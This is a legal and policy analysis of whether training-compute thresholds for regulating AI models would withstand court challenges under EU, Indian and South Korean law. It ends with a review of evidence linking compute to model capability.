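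Amazon then argued that lawmakers could have used a milder test, either qualitative criteria or a presumption that companies may rebut, as in the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The Commission had rejected qualitative criteria in its impact assessment because judging each platform separately would be slower and costlier and would leave companies unsure of their position. The court accepted this reasoning. It added that the existence of a less restrictive option would not by itself make the law invalid, because a measure must be manifestly inappropriate to be struck down.

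This part of the judgment supports the AI Act in two ways. A compute figure has the same administrative advantages as a user count. The Act also already contains the rebuttable presumption that Amazon wanted, so a developer would have less to complain about than Amazon did.

Amazon also argued that the impact assessment had underestimated its costs. The judges held that lawmakers don't always need an impact assessment and aren't bound by one, so over-optimistic figures would not by themselves make the law disproportionate. They noted that Amazon had given no estimate of the cost of changing its IT systems. Even heavy costs can be justified if the aim is important enough.

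On equal treatment, Amazon argued that small marketplaces, which the extra duties don't cover, had more illegal goods because large ones protect their reputations. The court answered that a large platform can expose far more people to illegal goods if something goes wrong. It also found it irrelevant that Amazon might have checked its listings effectively until then, because past success doesn't rule out future failures. An AI developer with an excellent safety record would presumably get the same answer.

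Amazon also pointed to platforms used by most people in a single small country, which fall below the threshold although they might do great harm there. The judges thought such platforms were less likely to create risks across the whole EU. They did not examine why the threshold was 45 million users rather than 40 million, beyond noting that lawmakers regarded 10% of the population as a significant share. The Court of Justice of the EU's *DSA* (2025), a press release on the judgment, describes the distinction between large and small platforms as "neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate".

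### Zalando and Stripchat

The fashion retailer Zalando is one of two European companies that have lost similar cases. It sells both its own goods and those of other merchants, and only the other merchants' listings make it an online platform under the DSA. Zalando said that about 30 million people a month saw those listings, but the Commission counted everyone who used the site, more than 83 million. According to Pingen (2025), in *GC*, the General Court accepted the Commission's count in September 2025 because Zalando could not separate the customers who had seen other merchants' listings from those who had not. The court also rejected Zalando's claims about legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality.

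The same difficulty can arise when counting compute. A developer might say that its final training run used 9 × 10^24 operations, while its cluster performed 1.3 × 10^25 over the same months, with the rest going to abandoned experiments. If its records can't separate the final run from the experiments, *Zalando* suggests that the Commission may count everything. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models include an annex on counting training compute, which will help careful developers avoid this problem.

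The other company was Technius, the Cypriot owner of the adult site Stripchat. The Commission designated Stripchat in December 2023 and dropped the designation in 2025, but Technius continued its lawsuit. Baldari reports in *Il Tribunale UE conferma* (2026) that the General Court dismissed the action on October 14, 2026. The official summary reproduced in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists legal certainty, equal treatment, the duty to give reasons and the right to be heard among the issues.

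These rulings are not final, because Zalando (C-724/25 P) and Amazon (C-40/26 P) have appealed to the Court of Justice (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission won *Amazon* but has cross-appealed. The cross-appeal may concern the General Court's rejection of the Commission's argument that Amazon had no right to raise its main challenge in the way it did. An AI developer would need to raise its challenge in the same way. Peers also notes that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, so the 45-million threshold already covers an AI product.

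### From users to compute

A developer could try to distinguish *Amazon* by pointing out that a user count measures exposure directly. A harmful listing on a platform with 45 million users can reach 45 million people, and a judge can see that without expert evidence. A compute count doesn't measure how many people use a model. It is only an indirect proxy for harm, so Parliament and the Council would have to defend two empirical claims, that compute indicates capability and that capability indicates harm.

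They might also have to show what they knew when they made those claims. In October 2024 the Court of Justice struck down an EU rule that made trucking companies return their vehicles to their home country every eight weeks, because Parliament and the Council could not show that they had enough information to judge whether the rule was proportionate. The General Court cited that judgment in *Amazon*, but only for its point that lawmakers don't always need an impact assessment.

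The trucking case is the best precedent for an AI developer. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no threshold for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service, explains that Parliament and the Council added the chapter on those models during negotiations. The Commission therefore could not have tested the 10^25 figure in the impact assessment that accompanied its proposal.

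Still, lawmakers had some basis for the figure. The Commission explained in December 2023 that 10^25 operations would catch the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The Act's preamble describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities and calls the figure an initial one that should change with the technology. Judges would assess the claim by what was known at the time, and it was reasonable in 2023. The consequences are also milder than in the trucking case, where truckers had to send every vehicle home. Crossing the threshold creates a presumption that the developer may contest.

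### From notification to designation

Suppose a start-up in Paris finishes training a model in December 2026 using 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU threshold and about one-fiftieth of what the leading models use. Article 51 presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", so it is classified as a model with systemic risk.

Under Article 52, the start-up must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may send arguments with the notification, but they must be "sufficiently substantiated" and show that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not pose systemic risks. If the Commission rejects them, the model remains classified as a model with systemic risk. The obligations probably apply while the Commission is deciding, since the presumption takes effect as soon as the model crosses the threshold.

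If the start-up says nothing and the Commission finds out, the Commission may designate the model itself. A provider whose model the Commission has designated on criteria other than compute can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal, if it has new and detailed reasons. Read literally, Article 52 doesn't give this right to a provider who crossed the threshold and failed to rebut the presumption.

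Ignoring the procedure now carries considerable risk. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

### What would count as a rebuttal?

The start-up has a good argument under the AI Act's definitions. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, and a systemic risk is one specific to high-impact capabilities. If the start-up's model scores far below the leading models on every serious benchmark, it doesn't seem to have high-impact capabilities. A developer challenging California's SB 53 has no equivalent argument.

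The Commission could reply that the definition doesn't say when the capabilities must have been the most advanced. Training methods have improved so much that a model trained on 2 × 10^25 operations today may well outperform GPT-4, the model that worried lawmakers in 2023. If the class covered only models near the current frontier, a model capable of helping with a biological attack could drop out of the class because others had overtaken it. A court would have to choose between these readings, and the wording slightly favors the start-up's.

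Arguments about the start-up's good conduct would probably fail, because Article 52 refers to the characteristics of the model, not those of its provider. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission expects a provider to make its case from the model's capabilities. The start-up might answer that "specific characteristics" is broader than capabilities and could include, for example, a design useful only for translating documents. Guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could agree.

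### How convincing must it be?

No court has interpreted Article 52 of the AI Act, but its rebuttal clause closely follows one in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest digital companies as "gatekeepers".

| | Digital Services Act | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 45 million monthly users in the EU | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users, plus a test of turnover or market value | More than 10^25 operations |
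| Effect of crossing it | The Commission must designate the platform | The company is presumed to be a gatekeeper | The model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities |
| Rebuttal | None | Arguments that "manifestly call into question" the presumption | Arguments demonstrating that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk |
| If the arguments are strong | Not applicable | The Commission opens a market investigation | The Commission takes the model out of the class |
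| Designation below the threshold | No | Yes | Yes |

The leading case on rebutting the DMA's gatekeeper presumption is *Bytedance v Commission*. The Commission designated ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a gatekeeper in September 2023. ByteDance argued that it should only have to raise doubts about the presumption to obtain a full investigation. The General Court dismissed its challenge in July 2024, holding that its arguments had to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption was open to question.

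ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice (C-627/24 P). On October 15, 2026, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court, proposed dismissing the appeal. *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) describes his opinion in detail. Biondi kept the General Court's standard and explained that a company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". In his view, the company must submit all its material with its notification, but the Commission must open an investigation if the arguments meet the standard, although the DMA only says that it "may". The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. It often follows its advocates general but doesn't have to, and it had asked Biondi to address only part of the appeal.

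Schrepel criticizes the "high degree of plausibility" standard. In ordinary EU competition law, the authority has to prove its case, and a company may bring new evidence before the General Court. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase and found it only in the judgment that ByteDance is appealing.

Courts might apply a lower standard to AI models, because the DMA's demanding test rests partly on the word "manifestly", which does not appear in Article 52 of the AI Act. But the AI Act is harsher in another respect. Under the DMA, a company only has to justify a closer look, and the Commission then investigates. Article 52 has no investigation stage, so a company must demonstrate its whole case in one submission. Both laws describe successful rebuttals as exceptional.

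Timing could be the bigger problem. If the Court of Justice adopts Biondi's view that all the evidence must come with the notification, and applies it to AI, the start-up will have two weeks to assemble its case. Those two weeks run from the moment it knows it will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. It would then have to argue from forecasts because it would have no finished model to test. A sensible court would let a provider add benchmark results later, but the wording of Article 52 does not clearly allow it.

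### The duty to keep the number current

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to update the threshold "when necessary". In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision combined with a way to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025.

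Progress since then has been slow. In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on reports of an internal note. In April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months. As of late November 2026, no delegated act appears to have changed the figure.

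The Commission may be breaking the law by not updating the threshold, which is meant to reflect the state of the art but no longer appears to, since leading models use about a hundred times as much compute. But Article 51(3) requires updates only "when necessary", which leaves room for judgment. Of the article's two examples of progress, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it. The Commission could plausibly say that it is still working out which effect matters more.

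The General Court has enforced a duty of this kind once, in *Sweden v Commission* (T-521/14). EU law gave the Commission until December 13, 2013 to adopt criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, saying it needed an impact assessment first. In December 2015 the court held that the duty was clear and that the assessment did not excuse the delay. Article 51(3) contains no deadline, which makes a similar suit over the compute threshold much harder to win.

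The start-up probably couldn't bring that suit anyway. Member states and EU institutions can bring an action for failure to act, but a private company has to show that the missing measure would have been addressed to it or would have concerned it directly and individually. That would be hard to show for a new threshold, which would apply to every developer. France or Germany could sue after formally asking the Commission to act and waiting two months. Neither appears to have done so, and governments usually find it easier to lobby the Commission than to sue it.

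### What the start-up could plead

The start-up can't challenge the AI Act directly either. Companies have about two months after publication to seek annulment of an EU law, and the Act was published in July 2024. Even within that period, the start-up would have had to show that the Act concerned it individually.

Amazon faced the same obstacle and used a plea of illegality, which allows a company challenging a decision addressed to it to argue that the general rule behind the decision is unlawful. The General Court allowed the plea because the Commission's decision applied the 45-million-user threshold and would have been unlawful if the threshold were invalid.

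An AI developer first needs a decision to challenge. Under the DSA, the extra duties begin only when the Commission designates a platform, so Amazon had a decision to challenge. The AI Act classifies a model without any decision, and a start-up that only notified the Commission might never receive one. The start-up should therefore submit rebuttal arguments even if it expects to lose, because it would then have two months to challenge a rejection in the General Court. It could also ignore the duties and challenge the fine, but few companies would risk losing 3% of their turnover.

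The start-up's strongest plea would be that the Commission had misjudged the model. Even where the Commission has discretion over technical questions, EU judges check that its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete and that it supports the conclusion. Meta partly won a case under the DMA on similar grounds. In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026), it contested the designation of Messenger and Facebook Marketplace after the Commission had rejected its rebuttal arguments without opening an investigation. The General Court upheld the Messenger designation and annulled the one for Marketplace. According to Agence Europe's *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace*, the Commission had wrongly believed it could rely on one set of data alone. The Commission would make a comparable mistake if it dismissed the start-up's benchmark results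 by pointing to the model's training compute.

The start-up could then use the Commission's inaction to support its reading of Article 52. Rebuttals can be exceptional only if most models above the threshold are among the most advanced. If the Commission keeps the threshold unchanged while the compute used to train the most advanced models grows a hundredfold, many models above it will lack high-impact capabilities. Even if a court refused to declare the threshold invalid, it could hold that the Commission may not treat rebuttals as rare when its own delay has made them necessary.

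Challenging the threshold directly as out of date would be harder, because EU courts normally judge a law by the facts at the time lawmakers adopted it. In Agrarproduktion Staebelow (C-504/04), a 2006 case about culling cattle because of mad cow disease, the Court of Justice said that EU institutions must change a rule when new information alters the perception of a risk. This resembles the American principle in *Chastleton*, but a court would probably say that Article 51(3) already provides for such changes and that the presumption remains rebuttable in the meantime.

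The start-up might also challenge how its compute was counted. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), TikTok challenged the fee that the largest platforms pay for their supervision. The General Court annulled the fee decision because the Commission had set its method for counting users in that decision, when the Digital Services Act required a delegated act. The AI Act lets the Commission adopt delegated acts on measuring training compute. If the Commission instead treated the annex to its guidelines as binding, a developer whose model crossed 10^25 only under the annex's method could object that the Commission had used the wrong legal instrument. This argument would not help a start-up at 2 × 10^25 whose total is above the threshold on any reasonable count.

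A delegated act that changed the number could be challenged in court on new grounds. The Commission would have to give reasons, and it could not replace compute with a measure such as revenue, because Article 51(3) allows it only to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators. If it lowered the figure to 10^24, newly covered developers could argue that deciding who falls under the law is an essential matter that the EU treaties reserve for Parliament and the Council. That argument would probably fail, because Parliament and the Council already decided that the class of covered models should follow the most advanced ones and left the Commission to adjust the measurement.

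The start-up's case would not end if a change were made in its favor. When the Commission withdrew the designation of Meta's Marketplace in April 2025, the withdrawal took effect only from that date, and the General Court let Meta continue because an annulment would also cover the earlier period. The start-up would have to comply while it waited for judgment, unless the court suspended its duties. Amazon obtained a partial suspension in September 2023 but lost it on appeal six months later. The General Court decided Amazon's main case almost 31 months after the designation. If a suit over 10^25 began today and took as long, it would end in the summer of 2029.

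## What would India's reasonable-classification test ask of a threshold?

India has no compute threshold yet. If its Parliament enacted one at 10^26 operations, the courts would probably uphold it. A developer would still have more grounds to challenge it than in the United States, because Indian judges sometimes look behind a law's stated purpose and have struck down a dividing line that the government couldn't explain.

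Article 14 of the Indian Constitution forbids the state to deny any person "equality before the law or the equal protection of the laws". "Any person" includes a foreign company, so OpenAI or Anthropic could sue. They could not rely on the freedoms of speech and trade in Article 19, which belong to citizens. The Karnataka High Court applied this limit to X in September 2025, when X challenged the government's online system for sending takedown notices. Indian companies can usually invoke Article 19 through their shareholders.

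### The two-part test

The basic test comes from the Supreme Court of India's *State of West Bengal v. Anwar Ali Sarkar* (1952). West Bengal had created special courts with a faster procedure and fewer safeguards for defendants, and it let the state government choose which cases to send there. One of these courts convicted Sarkar after an armed raid on a factory. He objected that the government could send him to a special court while someone accused of the same crime went to an ordinary one. The Supreme Court struck the provision down. Justice Das wrote that a law may classify people if the classification rests on an "intelligible differentia", meaning a real difference between those inside the group and those outside it, and that difference has a rational relation to the law's object. West Bengal's object was speedier trials, which gave the government no basis for choosing which cases to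 send to the special courts.

Das, by then Chief Justice, set out the principles more fully in the Supreme Court of India's *Shri Ram Krishna Dalmia vs. Shri Justice S. R. Tendolkar & Others* (1958). The government had ordered an inquiry into nine companies linked to the industrialist Ram Krishna Dalmia and his associates, which it suspected of misusing investors' money. Dalmia said the government had singled him out. The Court upheld the inquiry because even one person can form a class if special circumstances apply to him alone. Das added that the challenger bears the burden of proof, that a legislature may deal with the clearest cases of harm and leave the rest, and that a court may assume any facts that could conceivably have existed when the law was made.

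Most of this is American doctrine, and Das took several of the principles from American judgments. But he also limited the presumption in the government's favor. If neither the law nor the surrounding circumstances suggest a basis for the classification, judges need not assume there are "some undisclosed and unknown reasons" for hostile treatment. In *Beach*, the American cable case, the regulator could barely explain the exemption, so an Indian court might have ruled against the government.

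### Arbitrariness as a separate ground

In E. P. Royappa v. State of Tamil Nadu (1974), a senior civil servant complained that the state had moved him to a lesser post out of malice. He lost, but Justice Bhagwati used the case to widen Article 14. He called equality and arbitrariness "sworn enemies" and reasoned that an arbitrary act is itself unequal, so a claimant doesn't need to show that the state treated someone in the same position better.

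For decades judges disagreed about whether the rule against arbitrariness applied to statutes as well as to officials' decisions. In *State of Andhra Pradesh v. McDowell* (1996), the Supreme Court of India held that no court could strike down a statute merely for being arbitrary. In *Shayara Bano v. Union of India* (2017), the Court set aside instant divorce, by which a Muslim husband could end his marriage by saying "talaq" three times. Justices Nariman and Lalit rejected *McDowell* and held that a statute is void if it is "manifestly arbitrary", meaning that it was made capriciously, irrationally or without an adequate determining principle, or that it is excessive and disproportionate. Justice Kurian Joseph, the third judge in the majority, agreed that arbitrariness is a ground for challenging a statute, according to Bar and Bench's *Why Nariman J's treatise on arbitrariness may be a big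 development*. Viswanathan's *Manifest Arbitrariness and Plenary Legislation* describes the doctrine's reception as mixed, since critics think it invites judges to replace the legislature's views with their own.

Five judges confirmed the doctrine in February 2024, when they struck down a scheme for anonymous donations to political parties. *Chief Justice DY Chandrachud Majority Opinion Electoral Bonds judgement* identifies two ways a statute can fail. Its real purpose, as opposed to the one the state claims, may conflict with constitutional values, or the legislature may have treated very different degrees of harm alike. The Court found it manifestly arbitrary that Parliament had removed a cap limiting a company's donations to 7.5% of its average net profits, partly because this put loss-making companies on the same footing as profitable ones, even though a company with no profits is more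 likely to be buying favors when it donates.

That reasoning goes beyond the two-part test's concern with bad distinctions, so since 2024 a law can also fail for drawing too few distinctions.

### The match factories

The closest Indian precedent to a compute threshold concerns an excise duty on matches. In July 1967 the central government raised the duty to 4.30 rupees per gross (144 boxes of 50 matches) for factories that did not use machines. Those factories could pay 3.75 rupees instead if the manufacturer declared that it would sell no more than 75 million matches that financial year. The lower rate saved a manufacturer at most about 5,700 rupees a year.

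Big manufacturers could get the lower rate too. A factory that sold more than 100 million matches a year could cut back to 75 million and file the declaration, or its owner could split it into several smaller factories. An official tariff commission had already noticed larger firms splitting up. So on September 4, 1967, the government closed the lower rate to most factories that had not filed their declaration before that day. Parameswaran Match Works applied for its licence and filed its declaration on September 5.

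The Madras High Court ruled for Parameswaran, reasoning that filing papers a day earlier did not make one factory different from another with the same output. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Union Of India & Anr vs M/S. Parameswaran Match Works Etc* (Mathew, 1974). Mathew wrote that any date would be arbitrary to some extent, and that a date can stand even if the government gives no particular reason for it, unless it is capricious or whimsical. He also quoted Justice Holmes's "reasonable mark" formula, which American courts use.

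The concern about larger firms decided the case. The concession existed to protect small factories from larger competitors, and Mathew thought it would have failed if those competitors could claim it by splitting up. He also doubted that a genuine small producer would have waited to sign a declaration that saved it money. He did not ask whether Parameswaran was a piece split off from a larger firm. It may have been the kind of business the concession was meant to protect, and it lost because the government needed a date that nobody could plan around. A factory that started after the cut-off could still qualify under a separate clause for cooperatives and cottage producers recommended by a public commission, as the Supreme Court of India held in a later case on the same notification.

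A government lawyer defending a compute threshold would cite *Parameswaran* first, though it has two weaknesses as a precedent. Indian courts give the state especially wide latitude over tax concessions, and a duty to publish a safety framework is not a tax concession. The company also challenged only the cutoff date, so the Court never had to explain the limit of 75 million matches.

### A date nobody could explain

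The government lost a very similar case 14 years later. In March 1964 it reduced the duty on certain kinds of paperboard, but manufacturers who applied for a licence on or after November 9, 1963 qualified only if they had owned their factory on that date. The government's lawyers said the date came from an earlier notification, No. 110, but they could not produce it or say what it contained, although the appeal had been pending for twelve years. Sharma (1988), in *Govt. Of India vs Dhanalakshmi Paper And Board Mills*, struck down the condition. He distinguished *Parameswaran* because the date there was the day of the notification itself, and the reason for separating the past from the future is self-evident.

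An AI threshold has no equivalent of the date of issue. The choice of 10^26 is not self-explanatory, so the government would need to say, at least briefly, where the number came from.

If a developer won its challenge, an Indian court that followed *Dhanalakshmi* might release it from its duties rather than extend them to its rivals. The Court in that case struck out the condition and gave the lower rate to every manufacturer in the group. In *Barr*, the robocall case, the US Supreme Court instead extended the restriction to the callers who had been exempt.

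A government also can't count on winning just by mentioning evasion. In the donations case, it argued that the old cap had driven companies to donate through shell companies, and that removing the cap would discourage this. The judges compared this argument with a minister's 1985 speech and a 2017 letter from the Election Commission, which both indicated that the restrictions were meant to keep loss-making and shell companies from donating. In *Parameswaran*, by contrast, a commission's report supported the government.

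### India's existing size thresholds

India already regulates technology companies by size, although it counts users instead of computation.

| Measure | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Information Technology Rules, 2021 | 5 million registered users in India | Social media companies appoint compliance staff resident in India and publish monthly reports; messaging services must be able to identify a message's first sender |
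| Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025 | 20 million registered users for online shops and social media, 5 million for online gaming | Companies erase the data of users who have been inactive for three years |
| Draft Digital Competition Bill, 2024 | A test of turnover or market value, plus 10 million end users or 10,000 business users | Large digital companies face advance limits on favoring their own services |

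The 2021 rules let the government set the user threshold, which it did by notification. They also let the government impose the same duties on a smaller platform whose service creates a material risk of harm to national security or public order, among other interests. The EU's AI Act similarly combines a numerical threshold with a power of designation.

In the best-known lawsuit over these rules, WhatsApp challenged the requirement to identify a message's first sender, not the five-million threshold. It filed the case in the Delhi High Court in 2021 and says the requirement would force it to break its encryption.

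### Policy on frontier models

India's government has come close to regulating AI models directly once. In March 2024 the IT ministry advised platforms to get its permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable models to Indian users. After protests, a minister said the advice was aimed at significant platforms and not at start-ups, a distinction the text did not make. The ministry dropped the permission requirement within two weeks. Its November 2025 guidelines concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for the time being.

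The government changed course in 2026. In April a new official body, the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, was preparing to press for a single legal framework covering AI companies, including developers of large language models (Aryan, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, 2026). In July the IT ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, called for "a well-calibrated set of rules" and pointed out that even the United States was now regulating access to some frontier models (IANS, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026).

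On October 8 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, on subjects including safety, deepfakes and cybersecurity (The New Indian Express, *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus*, 2026). The paper had not appeared by December 6, when the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). So far, India's binding rules on AI mostly concern content on platforms. For example, since February 2026 platforms have had three hours to remove AI-generated material that a court or competent authority has flagged.

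### Testing a 10^26 rule

Suppose Parliament adopted the threshold in California's SB 53 and required every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework. A developer that used 1.1 × 10^26 operations sues because a rival that used 0.9 × 10^26 is exempt.

The two-part test would give a challenger little help. The amount of compute is a real and measurable difference, and its link to danger doesn't have to be tight. In the donations case, Chandrachud considered a rule requiring parties to report anyone who gives more than 20,000 rupees in a year. He accepted that some larger gifts would be innocent and some smaller ones might buy influence, but still treated the rule as a reasonable way to balance donors' privacy against voters' right to know. He wrote that the figure was debatable, but nobody had challenged it. The Supreme Court of India also held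 in that case that judges should review economic policy less strictly than laws affecting civil rights.

The developer's better arguments concern arbitrariness, and several of them would fail at once in an American court.

A foreign developer could argue that the real purpose of a 10^26 rule was to protect Indian companies, since for now the rule would fall almost entirely on foreign ones. The Indian government puts its own demand at 10,000 AI chips, which would probably need months of training to reach 10^26. The developer could also cite Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in* (2026), which reported that the government may ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. The Ninth Circuit refused to consider comparable evidence in *Olson*, the Uber case. Indian judges would probably look at it, but the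 government would have a good answer, which is that the law applies equally to Indian developers and the most advanced models happen to be foreign.

A company that used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model only for weather forecasting could complain that the law treats its model like a general-purpose chatbot. In the United States, *Murgia*, the case of the healthy police officer who had to retire at 50, would defeat that argument. In India, the company could rely on the ruling about loss-making donors. The government would cite *Murthy Match Works*, another 1974 case about the match duty, in which the Supreme Court let the government merge two groups of small producers despite real differences in their resources. The Court reasoned, in the judgment reproduced on the legal database Indian Kanoon, that experience had revealed abuses of the old distinction. Parliament could avoid the problem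 by limiting the rule to general-purpose models, as California does, or by letting a developer show that its model is harmless.

Indian courts can strike down a law as manifestly arbitrary if it is disproportionate, which is not a ground under American rational-basis review. A duty to publish documents is unlikely to be disproportionate, but a duty to obtain a licence before training might be if the government had no evidence about models of the size covered. An Indian start-up would have a stronger claim of disproportion under Article 19, which protects freedom of trade. In 2020 the Supreme Court relied on that freedom to strike down a central bank order that cut cryptocurrency businesses off from banks. The court accepted that the central bank could act before any damage occurred, but the central bank had not shown that any institution it regulated had suffered harm.

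**Age.** *Malpe Vishwanath Acharya v. State of Maharashtra* (1998) concerned a law that had frozen rents in Bombay at their 1940 level and that the state kept extending. The Supreme Court held that a law can become arbitrary with time, but let the provisions stand only because the law was about to expire. The American equivalent, *Chastleton*, may no longer carry much weight, whereas Nariman relied on *Malpe* in 2017. A developer could use *Malpe* if Parliament left the 10^26 threshold unchanged for many years and ordinary companies came to exceed it. As in the United States, the developer would have to show that models of that size were no longer dangerous, which is much harder than comparing old rents with the market.

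A law aimed at one company would be at more risk. *Dalmia* allows a class of one, but in October 2024 the Supreme Court of India (2024) struck down a Punjab law that closed Khalsa University, one of 16 private universities in the state. Punjab had said that the university would overshadow the historic Khalsa College next to it. The judges examined that claim, found it baseless, and held that the law was discriminatory and manifestly arbitrary. By contrast, the Ninth Circuit said in *Olson* that the legislature needed no data to support its beliefs.

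### If the ministry sets the number

Parliament may well leave the figure to the IT ministry, as the government did with the user threshold. Chandrachud wrote in 2024 that a statute "carries greater immunity" than rules made under it. Judges reviewing a rule mainly ask whether it conforms to its parent statute and whether the ministry ignored vital facts that the statute or the Constitution required it to consider.

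The Supreme Court applied this kind of review in Cellular Operators Association of India v. Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (2016). The regulator had made mobile companies pay customers one rupee for each dropped call, up to three a day. The Court struck the rule down, partly because the regulator's own technical paper had found that customers caused many of the drops. A ministry that adopted a 10^26 compute threshold after its advisers had reported that compute was a poor guide to danger would be in a similar position.

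Even so, the government may defend itself more freely than an American agency could. In *Dalmia* the Court considered facts that the government first supplied in sworn statements during the lawsuit, whereas *State Farm* confines an agency to the reasons it gave when it acted. The ministry could therefore commission a study of models near 10^26 after a developer sued. But it would need a statute before it could set a threshold, because the Information Technology Act of 2000 deals with intermediaries, which carry other people's content, and a company that trains a model is not obviously one.

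### South Korea's two standards

South Korea already has a compute threshold, and its Constitutional Court reviews unequal treatment under two standards. It set them out in a December 1999 case about bonus points, worth up to 5% of total marks, that men who had completed military service received in civil service exams. The Court applied a strict proportionality test because the Constitution specifically protects women against discrimination at work and because the points seriously restricted other people's access to public office. It struck the bonus down. Where neither condition holds, the Court forbids only arbitrary treatment and looks for some reasonable ground for the difference.

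The Court usually applies the lenient standard to business regulation. In 2018 it upheld a law that let local governments limit the opening hours of large supermarkets and make them close two days a month, while smaller shops stayed open.

A Korean developer that wanted the strict test would have to argue that the AI Basic Act seriously restricts its freedom of occupation, and a duty to assess and reduce risks probably doesn't. The government has also made its 10^26 threshold easier to defend by adding criteria on how advanced and how risky a system is, so a large but harmless model can fall outside it. The developer might do better to argue that the National Assembly should have chosen the number itself, because Article 75 of the Constitution lets a presidential decree fill in details only where a statute has specifically defined the scope of the delegation. But the Court tends to accept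 looser delegations on technical subjects that change quickly, and training compute is plainly one.

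## Does the evidence link training compute to risk?

The evidence only partly links training compute to risk. When a developer scales up a method it already uses, the larger training run usually produces a more capable model. This relationship is much weaker across different developers, or across models released a year or two apart. Some models below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations match the capabilities of models above California's threshold of 10^26. Very little research has tested whether models above a threshold are more dangerous than models below it. A legislature can defend a threshold without such tests, but an agency would find that difficult.

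### The dispute in 2024

AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in their 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argued that training compute correlates with capability and risk and is easy to estimate and check. They wanted regulators to use it as a first filter, not as a measure of danger. Developers above the threshold would notify the regulator and test their models, and the test results would help determine which precautions they had to take. If a model above the threshold turned out to pose little risk, its developer would have had to do only the notification and some testing.

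*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives a reason to examine the largest models most closely. A language model's average prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises, but its ability to do a particular task can jump. Small versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, while accuracy rose well above chance in versions trained with about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from pass-or-fail scoring. If the jumps are real, the largest models may have abilities that nobody has thought to test for. But the jumps don't help anyone choose between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations, because nobody knows where the next one will come.

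Sara Hooker, who led a research lab at the AI developer Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in a July 2024 essay, which Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarizes for policymakers. She argues that developers can make a model more capable without a larger training run by using better data, fine-tuning or a new architecture. A model's risk also depends on its training data, how much safety work its developer did and where people use it. Cohere cites a public leaderboard on which models with fewer than 13 billion parameters often matched much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B.

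These comparisons are weaker than they look. Parameter count doesn't determine compute, because a developer can train a small model on a lot of data. In both pairs the smaller model was also newer, so the results show that a given level of performance takes fewer resources to reach over time, which supporters of thresholds accept. They don't show that compute made no difference among models available at the same time.

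Cohere also wrote that existing models probably did not meet the thresholds. This was correct for the 10^26 threshold but not for the EU's threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the training compute of leading models, puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2.1 × 10^25. During the 2024 dispute, there was no publicly known model above 10^26 to examine.

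### Compute and capability since 2025

The cleanest evidence that more compute increases capability comes from a natural experiment. In 2024 Meta released eight Llama 3 text models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months. Methods had little time to improve, so the models differed mainly in scale. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted their benchmark scores to their pre-training compute (the compute for the first and usually largest stage of training, on general text). OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, did about as well as the fit predicted, or better.

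A law has to compare developers that use different methods. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one capability score and lists the scores beside any compute estimates it has.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Capability score (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 (121.4–133.4) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.7 (137.6–144.4) |
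| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.6 (135.3–143.0) |
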